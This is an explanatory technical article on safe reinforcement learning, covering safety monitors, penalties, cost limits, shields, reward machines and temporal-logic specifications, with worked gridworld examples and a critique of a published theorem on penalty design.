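# Safety monitors as a source of reward for agents that learn many tasks

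## What is a safety monitor, and how can it teach a learning agent?

A safety monitor is a program or model that checks whether an agent's behavior breaks a safety rule. It can simply raise an alarm when it detects a violation. If the agent learns from reward, a designer can also convert the verdict "unsafe" into a number and include it in the reward, so that over many attempts the agent learns to avoid whatever the monitor flags. Research on this belongs to safe reinforcement learning, which combines machine learning with older engineering methods for checking that a system follows a written rule.

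In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model) learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This creates a safety problem, because an agent that starts with no knowledge of what its actions do finds out by taking them, including harmful ones.

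### A floor with lava

In a simple example, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a floor of fifteen square cells, arranged in three rows of five. It starts in the bottom left corner. The goal is in the bottom right corner, and the three cells between the two corners are lava. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and falling into the lava gives nothing. Either one ends the attempt, which researchers call an episode. The floor is slippery, so one move in twenty takes the agent one cell down, whichever direction it chose.

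The agent's cell is the *state*, and a move is an *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each action. The agent's aim is to maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones weighted down:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal reached on the sixth move is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, and a goal reached on the eighth is worth only about 4.8, so the agent earns less the longer it takes to reach the goal.

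The formal model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a rule that assigns rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The agent usually starts without knowing the probabilities and has to learn from experience.

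Two routes matter on this floor. The edge route goes up one row, along the edge of the lava, and down to the goal. The detour uses the top row, and the agent climbs back to it after a slip.

| | Edge route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Moves, without slips | 6 | 8 |
| Chance of falling into the lava | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Expected return | 4.99 | 4.50 |
| Expected return if lava pays −10 | 3.95 | 4.45 |

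If the goal is the only source of reward, the edge route has the higher expected reward, because saving two moves adds more than the one-in-seven chance of getting nothing takes away. An agent that learns well will therefore take that route and fall into the lava on one trip in seven.

### Penalty, limit and shield

A monitor for this floor needs a single *label*, a named fact about the current situation: whether the agent's cell is lava. Its *specification*, the statement of what counts as safe, is "never enter lava", and entering lava is a *violation*. A rule that depends on the past, such as one that allows lava once the agent has built a bridge, needs a monitor with some memory. A designer can write such a monitor as a finite-state machine. The designer separately decides how to use the monitor's verdict. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025)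 sorts the field's methods by this decision. Some reshape the reward, some add a second cost function, and some block unsafe actions while the agent runs.

Reshaping the reward here means adding a *penalty* for lava, say −10. The detour then scores higher than the edge route (last row of the table), and a good learner will come to choose it. With a penalty of 1, the edge route would still score higher, but Grbic and Risi (2020) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* that too high a penalty may keep an agent from learning anything. A penalty of any size still leaves the agent free to step into the lava. The agent is penalized only after it falls in, and a beginner has to fall more than once. The simplest learners keep a separate estimate for every pair of state and action, so stepping right from the start cell into the lava teaches such an agent nothing about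 stepping down into it from above. Even this tiny floor has four pairs that lead into lava, not counting slips. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even after exploration ends, when an agent takes only the actions it currently rates best, it may still choose unsafe ones.

The second use keeps safety out of the reward and counts it separately, as a *cost* with a limit. The formal model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which *CSPO* (2026) defines as an MDP with added cost functions $c_i$, each with its own limit $d_i$. The agent seeks the highest expected return $J(\pi)$ among the policies π whose expected costs all stay within their limits:

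$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

On the lava floor, suppose each fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05 falls per trip, ignoring the discount for simplicity. The edge route averages 0.143 falls per trip, which is over the limit, and the detour averages 0.008, which is far under it. The agent can take the edge route on 31% of its trips and the detour on the rest, which averages 0.05 falls per trip and gives a higher return than the detour alone. This solution is allowed because the limit applies to the average, so no single fall breaks it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) accordingly describes the constrained model's safety guarantees as only statistical.

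*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for setting the limit to zero, because a positive limit confuses the statement of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. That is persuasive where a perfectly safe policy exists. On a slippery floor, the only such policy is to stay in the left-hand column forever, because two slips in a row can drop the agent into the lava even from the top row. A common way of enforcing the limit also resembles a penalty more than the formula suggests. The algorithm applies a penalty to each unit of cost, raising it while the agent is over the limit and lowering it while the agent is under. The penalty adjusts in response to violations, so some violations have to occur.

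A *shield* acts earlier, checking each action before the agent carries it out and blocking or replacing it if it is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. The shield can come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the agent and replace the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

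A shield has to look more than one step ahead. On the lava floor, a shield that checks only the cell the agent is heading for will forbid "down" from the middle row but permit "right", so the agent will walk along the rim, with its one-in-seven chance of falling. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car driving towards a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal happens. They also describe a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds while up to two litres flow in per second. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though that level is itself safe.

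Such foresight comes from reasoning backwards from the harm. Every cell directly above the lava is dangerous, since a slip there ends in lava whatever the agent does. The top-row cells above those are dangerous too, since a slip leads to a dangerous cell. Only the two outer columns remain, and the agent can never cross from one to the other. An absolute guarantee is this restrictive because it treats an unlikely slip like a certain one. Könighofer and colleagues describe a milder version, in which an action counts as safe if the chance of disaster within a set number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the most careful behaviour afterwards. With a threshold of 3%, the shield on this floor would block the step onto the rim, where every move carries a 5% risk, and leave the top row open. If the agent slips onto the rim anyway, no action passes the test and the shield needs a fallback,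 such as allowing only the least risky move.

The milder shield checks the risk of each step separately, without adding the risks already taken. An untrained agent that wanders up and down the top row repeatedly takes a small permitted risk, so its total risk can exceed the threshold.

All of this requires a model of the environment, or at least of its safety-relevant parts. The model that Alshiekh and colleagues use can be coarse, as long as it includes everything that can actually happen. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield with a strict safety guarantee during both training and use, provided the designer knows the safety-relevant dynamics. When these dynamics are unknown, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents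 a method that estimates the probabilities while the agent explores and computes the shield from the estimate. This brings back some of the original problem, because the estimate improves only through exploration.

### Safe while learning, or safe once trained

An evaluation needs to count both the violations an agent commits during training and those its finished policy commits, since a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

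*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) compares a penalty, a cost limit and shields in LogiCity, a simulated town on a grid. The agent drives to a goal, and during school hours pedestrians stand on the shortest route. On one of the two maps, the car has inertia. With probability 0.3 it repeats its last move instead of the one the agent just selected, so braking right in front of the pedestrians may fail.

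Their own shield evaluates whole stretches of driving, each running to the next crossing in some direction. A one-step monitor rates the safety of every move, and a neural network learns from experience to predict the product of those ratings over the stretch. This product is the probability that the car will complete the stretch safely. The agent becomes less likely to choose stretches with a low predicted probability.

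On the map with inertia, every method ended with a nearly optimal policy. Episodes there stop at the first violation, so a nearly optimal policy must seldom commit one, and the finished agents would have looked about equally safe. The methods differed much more in how many violations occurred during training. When Ascari and colleagues tuned the competing methods, agents under a penalty averaged between 94 and 112 violations by the end of training, depending on the size of the penalty, and agents under a cost limit averaged between 77 and 95. In the main comparison, agents with the new shield committed about 80% fewer violations than either of these groups, and 75% fewer than agents with a shield that looks one step ahead. A version whose network had learned its predictions beforehand reduced violations by 98 to 99%, but the online version is the fairer comparison because its network learns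 from the same steps in which the violations are counted.

On the larger map, where the safe route is a long detour, the agents with lower violation counts never learned the task, so the counts can mislead when read by themselves. With penalties of every size from 0.1 to 1, the agents finished with a return of zero and about 140 violations each. Under a cost limit of zero, agents trained with one setting of the penalty adjustment reached the goal but committed 817 violations while learning, whereas a more aggressive setting led to 206 violations and a return of zero. The agent with the one-step shield also had few violations and no success on this map, but the same agent failed without a shield too, so the shield may not be the cause.

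Shielding can cause the opposite failure, in which the agent stays safe during training but learns an unsafe policy. Suppose a shield placed after the agent replaces "down" with "right" at the edge of the lava, and the agent credits "down" with the reward that followed. The agent never falls in, and it may well learn that "down" is a good choice. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training. They reach the same conclusion for a variant that punishes the agent for each action the shield blocks, because the punishment does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions.

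Which count matters depends on where the training takes place. *SB-TRPO* explicitly targets only the finished policy and assumes training in a simulator or some other controlled setting, where a fall into lava wastes a little computing time. A robot that learns on a factory floor can cause real damage, so its violations during training matter too.

### From one task to many

If the goal moves to another cell, much of what the agent has learned about routes becomes useless, but everything it has learned about lava still holds. An agent that starts from scratch will fall into the lava as often as it did the first time, so it makes sense to learn safety once and carry it over to new tasks. Grbic and Risi's method assumes that the hazards are the same in every task and only the goals change, as for a robot that must find different targets in a maze with the same crevasses.

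Training of this kind uses a *family of tasks*, a collection of MDPs that usually share their states and actions but differ in rewards, starting points or how the environment responds. *Meta-learning* means training an agent across such a family so that it can learn a new task from it with little experience. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes this as two nested loops. The inner loop, called *adaptation*, is ordinary learning on one task. The outer loop draws task after task, runs the inner loop on each, measures how well the resulting policies do, and changes what the inner loop starts from, such as the initial network weights or the learning rule itself, so that the next adaptation goes better.

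A robot chef is one example. Every kitchen has a different layout, and training the robot from scratch in a customer's kitchen would be slow and possibly dangerous, because an untrained robot moves at random. A robot that has practised adapting to many kitchens needs only a little training in a new one. However, that practice requires much more training data overall, collected beforehand, and the skill may not carry over to a kitchen unlike any in the training set. Safety habits learned this way may also fail to carry over to unfamiliar settings.

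The distinction between safety during training and final safety also applies to adaptation within each new task. Beck and colleagues note that some applications allow a free period of exploration in each new task, when nothing the agent does counts, and that agents trained with such a period learn to take more risks during it. In other applications, every step counts. If the new task takes place in a real kitchen, violations during adaptation are real accidents, and a designer who wants to prevent them has to make them count in the outer loop.

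Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, combine the monitor and the family of tasks in a method called Progressive Safeguarded Learning (PSL). They compare it to the way parents prepare children for risk, with strict rules that loosen as the child matures and early caution that carries over. In their gridworld, modelled on the game Minecraft, the first monitors forbid all contact with lava and with creepers, the game's exploding monsters. A later one permits lava once the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, where it might build a bridge. The agent begins learning under the new rule with what it learned under the old one. Omi and colleagues criticise constrained-MDP methods for doing nothing to minimise violations while the policy is still forming, and they intend PSL to keep those violations low.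 But PSL's monitor penalises violations without blocking them, so only what the agent has learned under earlier rules keeps it out of the lava.

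## How do designers write a safeguard?

One of the later rules in PSL's gridworld forbids the agent from stepping into lava until it has collected wood and then gone to a workbench. Suppose the top row of the lava floor contains wood and a workbench, and two agents stand on the same cell of the middle row, both about to step down into the lava. One has been to the wood and then to the workbench, and the other has come straight from the start. The rule permits the first agent's step and forbids the second's.

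A reward that depends only on the current cell and the chosen move gives both agents the same number. A reward of −10 would penalize the first agent for a step that the rule permits, a reward of 0 would leave the second agent's violation unpunished, and no number in between is right for both. The rule is *non-Markovian*, meaning that whether a step breaks it depends on how the agent got there. The designer could use the agent's entire history as its state, but there are more than a million sequences of ten moves on this floor, so the agent would almost never meet the same state twice. Most of that history is also irrelevant, because the rule depends only on whether the agent has picked up wood and whether it has since reached the workbench. A finite-state machine can easily store those two facts.

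### The machine, state by state

The machine for this rule uses three labels: wood, workbench and lava. After every move, a detector reports the label of the agent's new cell, if it has one, and a table determines the machine's next state.

| Current state | Wood | Workbench | Lava | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Carrying | Start | Violated | Start |
| Carrying | Carrying | Bridge | Violated | Carrying |
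| Bridge | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The agent must get wood before going to the workbench, because going there without wood changes nothing. In the Bridge state, the rule no longer restricts the agent.

Omi and colleagues define a safeguard as a machine $(Q, q_0, \Sigma, F, \delta)$, where $Q$ is the finite set of states, $q_0$ is the initial state, $\Sigma$ is the input alphabet, $F$ is the set of *accepting states* and $\delta$ is the transition table. The alphabet contains every combination of labels, because a cell may carry several at once. Three labels make eight combinations, so in a world where wood can lie in lava, the table needs eight columns and the designer must decide what happens in each. On this floor, the accepting states are Start, Carrying and Bridge, and a run that ends in any of them satisfies the rule.

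Violated is a *rejecting state* because no later label leads back to an accepting one. The formal definition in Omi and colleagues' paper covers groups of states that can all reach one another, where no state is accepting and the group is not part of a larger such group. The printed definition omits the condition that no transition leads out of the group, although the paper's explanation relies on it. Under the printed definition, if a designer made Bridge the only accepting state, Start would count as rejecting, and the agent would receive penalties from its first step, before doing anything wrong.

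A safe run might produce the labels none, wood, workbench, none, lava. The machine then passes through Start, Carrying, Bridge, Bridge and Bridge, and the lava at the end brings no penalty. An unsafe run might produce none, wood, lava, workbench. The machine then passes through Start and Carrying to Violated, and stays there even when the agent reaches the workbench.

Omi and colleagues built this machine by adding labels and conditions to simpler ones. In their last safeguard, a creeper counts as safe once the agent has collected wood and iron and gone to a smithing table, where it might make a sword.

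### Running the machine beside the environment

The machine only helps the learner if the learner can see its state. The agent's state then becomes a pair, such as (this cell, Bridge) for the first agent above and (this cell, Start) for the second, and the two pairs can have different rewards. The environment and the safeguard, running in step, form the *combined process*. From the pair (s, q), action a leads to the pair (s′, q′) with probability

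$$P(s' \mid s, a) \sum_{l \,:\, \delta(q,l) = q'} \Lambda(l \mid s')$$

where Λ(l | s′) is the probability that the detector reports the labels l in state s′. A perfect detector always reports the true labels. Everything in this expression depends on the current pair and the action, so the combined process is an MDP again, and standard learning algorithms apply to it. The best policy needs no memory beyond the pair. To someone who watches only the floor, though, the agent appears to remember its errands, because on the same cell it steps into the lava in one case and walks around it in the other.

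Omi and colleagues then define the reward by the safeguard's new state:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_N & \text{if } q' \text{ is a rejecting state} \\ r_M & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_M$ is the environment's own reward and $r_N$ is the penalty, which replaces $r_M$ at every step after the violation until the episode ends.

On the lava floor, the combined process has 15 × 4 = 60 states. In a video game it would have far too many to list, but the training program doesn't need to list them. It stores only the safeguard's current state and looks up one table entry after each move. Omi and colleagues therefore call the combined process "fictitious".

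*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) tested what happens when the agent cannot see the monitor's state. The agent moves on a grid of letters and must visit A, B, C and D in order. Stepping onto C is correct after A and B, and means failure at any other time. Within 1,000 training episodes, agents that saw the monitor's state learned to succeed every time, while agents that saw only the grid never learned the task reliably. However, the agents stored what they learned in a table of values, and a neural network with memory might have done better without the monitor's state.

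The same construction can reward progress. A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that outputs rewards as it changes state, and a safeguard is a reward machine for a safety rule. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must go to a coffee machine and then to an office. In the paper's definition, the accepting state means the agent has finished the task, and the rejecting state means it has failed beyond recovery. A safeguard's accepting states show only that nothing has gone wrong so far.

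Rewarding progress can make a large difference. In Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, an agent has to pick up a key and then open a door, and a reward machine with three states rewards each step. On a 12-by-12 grid, agents with the machine opened the door after 27 moves on average. Agents rewarded only for opening the door averaged 926 moves, which corresponds to one success in five training runs. The agents without the machine also succeeded only once in five runs on the smallest grid, 6 by 6, but they did as well as the agents with the machine on the next size up. Five runs per grid are too few to tell how the benefit grows with size. The agents with the machine also saw its state, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra reward.

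### The same rule in temporal logic

Transition tables become hard to write and check as rules grow, so many designers write a formula instead and let a program build the machine. A common language for this is linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, where a trace is the sequence of labels from one episode. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨):

- G p, "always p", is true if p holds at every step from now to the end.
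- F p, "eventually p", is true if p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q, "p until q", is true if q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

A first attempt at the lava rule might be

$$\neg\text{lava} \;\, U \;\, \big(\text{wood} \wedge (\neg\text{lava} \;\, U \;\, \text{workbench})\big)$$

In words, there is no lava until the agent reaches the wood, and from then on no lava until it reaches the workbench. This looks right, but "until" requires its second part to happen at some point. An agent that takes the detour to the goal and touches neither wood nor lava would break the formula, although it has done nothing unsafe. The designer has to add the case in which the agent never enters lava at all:

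$$G\,\neg\text{lava} \;\vee\; \Big(\neg\text{lava} \;\, U \;\, \big(\text{wood} \wedge (\neg\text{lava} \;\, U \;\, \text{workbench})\big)\Big)$$

A fourth operator, "release", makes the extra case unnecessary. The formula p R q is true if q holds up to and including the first step at which p holds, or to the end if p never does. If no cell carries two labels, the following formula permits exactly the same runs:

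$$\big(\text{wood} \wedge (\text{workbench} \;\, R \;\, \neg\text{lava})\big) \;\, R \;\, \neg\text{lava}$$

It is harder to read, but the choice between the two versions can change the reward.

### From formula to reward

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) compares two ways of turning formulas into reward. In both, the designer gives each formula a weight. A *Boolean monitor* is the formula's finite-state machine, which outputs the weight in accepting states and zero in all others.

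A *graded monitor* measures how well the agent satisfies the formula, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each label is now a number in that range. "Not p" has the value 1 − p, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Eventually" takes the highest value in the trace so far and "always" takes the lowest, so the monitor stores only a few numbers and updates them at every step. The program builds a small monitor for each part of the formula and joins them, and the combined monitor's size is proportional to the formula's length.

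In Cartpole, for example, an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The label "balanced" is 1 when the pole is vertical and falls to 0 at a tilt of 0.209 radians. If the worst tilt so far is 0.1 radians, the value of "always balanced" is 0.52, and with a weight of 4 it adds about 2.1 to the reward. The Boolean monitor would give the full 4 for any tilt within the limit.

When a safety formula fails, the monitor outputs a fixed number ζ, either zero or negative, at that step and every later one, regardless of the rewards the other formulas would have given. Adalat and Belardinelli give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. The episode continues, but the car should not be able to bring its return back to positive. Rewards from before the violation still count, as they do in PSL.

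The program recognises a safety formula by its form. The formula must not contain "until" or "eventually", and "not" may apply only to single labels. The lava rule passes this test when written with "release" but fails when written with "until", even though both versions describe the same rule. A designer who chooses the more readable "until" version therefore loses the override.

### Monitors against hand-written rewards

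Adalat and Belardinelli tested both monitors in twelve simulated environments. They compared the monitors with each environment's hand-written reward, which they changed only in Cartpole, by adding a reward for the cart's position. Because the three kinds of reward have different scales, they scored every agent by a separate measure of task completion, which they computed at the end of each episode and hid from the agent. The scores below are averages over all training episodes, so an agent that learns slowly gets a low score even if its final policy is good.

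| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
| Cartpole | 44.67% | 30.92% | 33.34% |
| Mountain Car | 39.82% | 37.04% | 42.28% |
| Pendulum | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |
| Cliff Walking | 85.33% | 84.38% | 84.95% |
| Taxi | 71.19% | 46.50% | 52.76% |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.78% | 7.43% | 14.43% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.45% | 43.44% | 45.61% |
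| Island Navigation | 96.81% | 76.37% | 76.72% |
| Conveyor Belt | 60.96% | 27.10% | 28.70% |
| Sokoban | 50.23% | 52.00% | 53.15% |

The graded monitor scored higher than the Boolean one in eleven of the twelve. The exception is Frozen Lake, where the Boolean monitor scored three points higher. Both monitors used the same formulas and the same yes-or-no labels there, so the gap must come from something other than the specification, perhaps from when each monitor gives its reward. This result also contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that the graded monitor consistently matches or outperforms the Boolean one.

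The gap is by far the largest in Acrobot, where an agent has to swing a two-part arm up to a certain height using only a motor at the elbow. The Boolean monitor rewards the agent only for reaching the height, while the graded monitor also rewards it for getting closer. Adalat and Belardinelli attribute the advantage of graded monitors to this denser feedback. But their graded specification for Acrobot also rewards upward speed and uses different weights, so the 90-point gap does not measure the effect of grading alone. Sparse feedback also cannot fully explain the Boolean monitor's failure, because the standard Acrobot reward is just as sparse (−1 per step until the arm reaches the height), and agents with the hand-written reward scored 99%.

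The hand-written reward ranked first in nine environments, including two of the three that DeepMind designed to test safety. In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the water around it. Both monitors used the same yes-or-no labels there, so their nearly equal scores are no evidence about grading. It is less clear why both fell 20 points short, but the weights may be part of the reason. "Never in the water" has a weight of 100 and "eventually at the goal" a weight of 50. A monitor that gives reward at every step gives the agent 100 for each step it stays out of the water. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent gets more reward by walking around the island. It would still get a middling score, because the hidden measure gives partial credit for being near the goal.

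Adalat and Belardinelli do not report whether their agents did this, but Gómez Ruiz and colleagues saw something similar in their own version of Cartpole. The cart had to visit region A, then move to region B and stay there. Their machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after the visit to A, and 10 in B. Some agents kept collecting 2 per step and never went on to B. The designers then added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on A's side of the track for 300 steps in a row. With it, all ten training runs reached a total reward of around 3,000, whereas some runs without it had stayed near 800.

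In Conveyor Belt, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, and the agent has only four or five steps to push it off. The episode continues after the vase breaks, but the safety override then holds the reward constant, so the agent gets no more information about what to do from the remaining steps. Both monitors scored less than half as much as the hand-written reward. In Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its way without getting it stuck. The graded specification includes a label for a stuck box, with the value 1 in a corner and ½ against a single wall. The monitors did slightly better than the hand-written reward in this environment.

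Part of the general gap arises because Adalat and Belardinelli limited their monitors to the information that the agent observes, while some hand-written rewards use more. They also found it hard to define good graded labels for small grids. Straight-line distance to the goal ignores obstacles, so it rewards the agent for exploring dead ends.

The paper proves that a graded monitor always computes the value of its formula correctly. The proof does not cover whether the formula describes what the designer wants, and the results suggest that this is the harder part. For example, the paper's appendix gives "never in a hole" a weight of −10 for Frozen Lake, which, taken literally, penalizes the agent for staying safe. The minus sign is probably a misprint, but the specification is valid, and a program would compile it without an error. The scores also do not measure safety directly, since none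 of the columns counts violations.

### Counting and deadlines

Some rules, such as "put back as many tools as you took out", need more memory than a finite-state machine has. A machine for up to three tools needs separate states for one, two and three, and has none for a fourth. The Runtime Monitoring Language, which Donnelly and colleagues use, avoids this limit by letting a specification store values and compare them later. It also gives four verdicts. "True" and "false" are final, so "false" serves as a rejecting state, while "currently true" and "currently false" can still change.

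In a test by Donnelly and colleagues, the agent reads a number between 1 and 10 at the letter A and must later visit the letter D that many times. Agents with the new monitors learned the task for every number. The rival method used counters, and its machines had been written for numbers up to 3, so they failed on anything larger. For the small numbers, however, one version of the rival learned faster. A monitor that can store any number can have infinitely many states, and simple learners are then no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. The team therefore used only ten numbers. They leave tests in safety environments to future work.

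Other rules involve measurements and time limits. *Signal temporal logic* replaces yes-or-no labels with inequalities, such as "distance below 10 metres", and attaches time intervals to "always", "eventually" and "until". Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use it to describe a driver who follows another car too closely for ten steps in a row. A reward machine treats this pattern as a single event, so following too closely for only a moment does not trigger the event.

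*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) builds the reward machine from the formula itself. If the rule is "whenever you leave this region, return within 30 steps", each departure starts a clock. The machine keeps a list of the clocks still running, and this list becomes part of the agent's state, just as the safeguard's state does in the combined process. They prove that a policy with the highest possible return, which is 1, satisfies the specification with probability 1. The result sets no limit on how often a policy with a return slightly below 1 breaks the rule.

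Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on Cartpole and four simulated robot arms and hands. The agent had to visit one side and then the other, return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, and never go too far out. Without the 30-step deadline, agents with the machine soon satisfied the specification in every episode, except in one robot-arm task. With the deadline, they still satisfied it almost always in all five tasks, while agents that relied on a record of past observations or on a neural network with memory did much worse than they had without it. Those agents also received a different reward, so the machine's memory may not explain the whole difference. The list of clocks had room for 50 entries, and Bozkurt and colleagues note that rules with many simultaneous deadlines could fill it. The method treats any clock that does not fit as a failure.

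### Learning the machine from data

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, call writing a reward machine and its labels by hand a "daunting task", and several groups are trying to automate it. Parac and colleagues' program searches for a short machine that fits the episodes so far, and searches again when a new episode contradicts it. Its input must include whether each episode ended in success, ended in a dead end or remained unfinished. The program uses the dead ends to place the rejecting state, so an agent has to break a safety rule before it can learn the rule this way.

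Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the detector as well. A neural network turns the agent's position, or an image of the grid, into symbols, and a second set of adjustable numbers serves as the transition table. Training adjusts both until they predict the rewards the agent received. This generally worked better than an ordinary network with memory, especially when the task included objects that the agent must always avoid. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate and unmistakable negative reward for touching such an object. But whoever supplies that reward must already be able to recognise a violation. Dewidar and Umili also set the number of symbols to the true number, which a designer would not normally know.

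Shehab and colleagues work from an agent's movements and policy, without rewards or labels. This requires an agent that already behaves as it should. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns from demonstrations and handles the safety constraints in a separate preparatory step. The separate step makes sense because good demonstrations contain no violations. If nobody in them walks through lava, the learner cannot tell whether lava is dangerous or merely out of the way. Language models can also draft a reward machine from a description in ordinary language, as in *ARM-FM* (2025).

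### What the designer still has to supply

Omi and colleagues write their safeguards by hand, and their lava rule casts doubt on their claim that these leave "no room for the unintended consequences of reward misspecification". The machine enters the Bridge state when the agent reaches the workbench with wood, whether or not the agent builds anything there. If the agent then leaves without a bridge and walks into the lava, the safeguard records no violation. A label for "has a bridge" would solve this, but the designer has to foresee the need for it.

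Each label also needs a detector. On a grid, the program can read "lava" directly from the map, but a robot has to recognise it from camera images, and a recognition error puts the safeguard in the wrong state. Omi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like most, assumes some prior knowledge of the unsafe elements and of whether the agent can detect them.

Designers also have to know about every hazard. Their first list contained lava and creepers, which were easy to identify because the designers had built the world themselves. If the floor also had an unlabeled pit, the safeguard would stay in an accepting state while the agent fell in, so the agent would receive no penalty.

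## Does a penalty make the best policy safe?

Even with the right safeguard and a detector that never misreads a label, a designer still has to choose the penalty $r_N$ that the agent receives at every step after a violation. Omi and colleagues state in Theorem 15 that, for any penalty below the task reward ($r_N < r_M$), a policy that maximizes expected return in the combined process also maximizes the probability of never violating the specification.

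The lava floor example suggests that a penalty may not make the best policy safe. Suppose that falling into the lava no longer ends the episode but brings a reward of −0.1 at that step and every later one. With γ = 0.9, these penalties have a discounted sum of −1 at the moment of the fall. With this penalty, the edge route still has a higher expected return than the detour, although the agent falls in far more often.

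### What the proof assumes

The proof begins with a correct step. Every policy produces some runs that stay safe and some that don't, so its expected return is a weighted average of the two:

$$E[G] = E[G \mid \text{safe}] \cdot \Pr(\text{safe}) + E[G \mid \text{violation}] \cdot \Pr(\text{violation})$$

Omi and colleagues then replace both conditional returns with constants:

$$E[G] = \frac{r_M}{1-\gamma} \Pr(\text{safe}) + \frac{r_N}{1-\gamma} \Pr(\text{violation})$$

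The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, so $r/(1-\gamma)$ is the return from receiving $r$ at every step forever. The rest is algebra. Since Pr(violation) = 1 − Pr(safe), the expression becomes

$$E[G] = \frac{r_M - r_N}{1-\gamma} \Pr(\text{safe}) + \frac{r_N}{1-\gamma}$$

Because the penalty is below the task reward, the first fraction is positive, so the policy with the highest return is the one most likely to stay safe.

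The trouble is in the replacement. It charges a violating run the penalty from its very first step, whereas the safeguard passes on the task reward until the violation happens. If the first penalty arrives after T safe steps, the return is really

$$\frac{(1-\gamma^T)\, r_M + \gamma^T r_N}{1-\gamma}$$

which is close to the return of a safe run when T is large. The replacement also treats $r_M$ as one fixed number, although a task reward is only useful because it differs between good and bad behaviour.

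### A late violation is cheap

To isolate the effect of timing, we can set the task reward to 0 everywhere, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of −1 per step. A violation at the start then reduces the return by 10. The agent can choose between two policies. The gamble has a 10% chance of violating immediately and otherwise stays safe forever. The delay stays safe for 40 steps and then violates with certainty.

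| Policy | Chance of violation | Return according to the proof | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10% | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Delay | 100% | −10 | −0.15 |

The delay reduces the return so little because 0.9⁴⁰ is about 0.015. An agent that maximises its return will therefore pick the policy that is certain to break the rule. Raising the penalty doesn't change this choice, because it multiplies both returns by the same factor. With a penalty of −1,000 per step, the gamble has a return of −1,000 and the delay has a return of about −148.

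Removing the discount does not solve the problem in PSL's setting either. In training, PSL minimises the negative sum of undiscounted rewards over an episode of fixed length. In an episode of 100 steps, a 10% chance of violating on the first step leads to 10 penalties on average, while a certain violation that begins five steps before the end leads to only 5.

If episodes have a fixed length, a simple fix is to apply the penalty once, on the last step, if the safeguard is in a rejecting state at that point. The penalty is the same whenever the violation happens, so with a constant task reward the best policy is the safest one. But the agent gets no signal when it steps into the lava and has to work out later which step caused the penalty.

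### A tempting item

The other flaw occurs even when a perfectly safe policy exists. Suppose an agent can stay where it is forever for a return of 0, or pick up an item worth 10 from a cell with no safe exit. If it takes the item, it violates the rule on the next step and receives −1 per step from then on. With γ = 0.9, those penalties add up to −9, so taking the item gives a return of 10 − 9 = 1, which is higher than the return for staying safe. This happens even though the penalty of −1 is below every task reward in this world, as the theorem requires.

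Here a larger penalty does help. Taking the item is no longer worthwhile once the penalty is below about −1.11 per step. But the threshold depends on how long the agent can put off the violation. The penalty has to be below about −8.2 if the violation comes 20 steps after the agent takes the item, and below about −68 if it comes 40 steps after.

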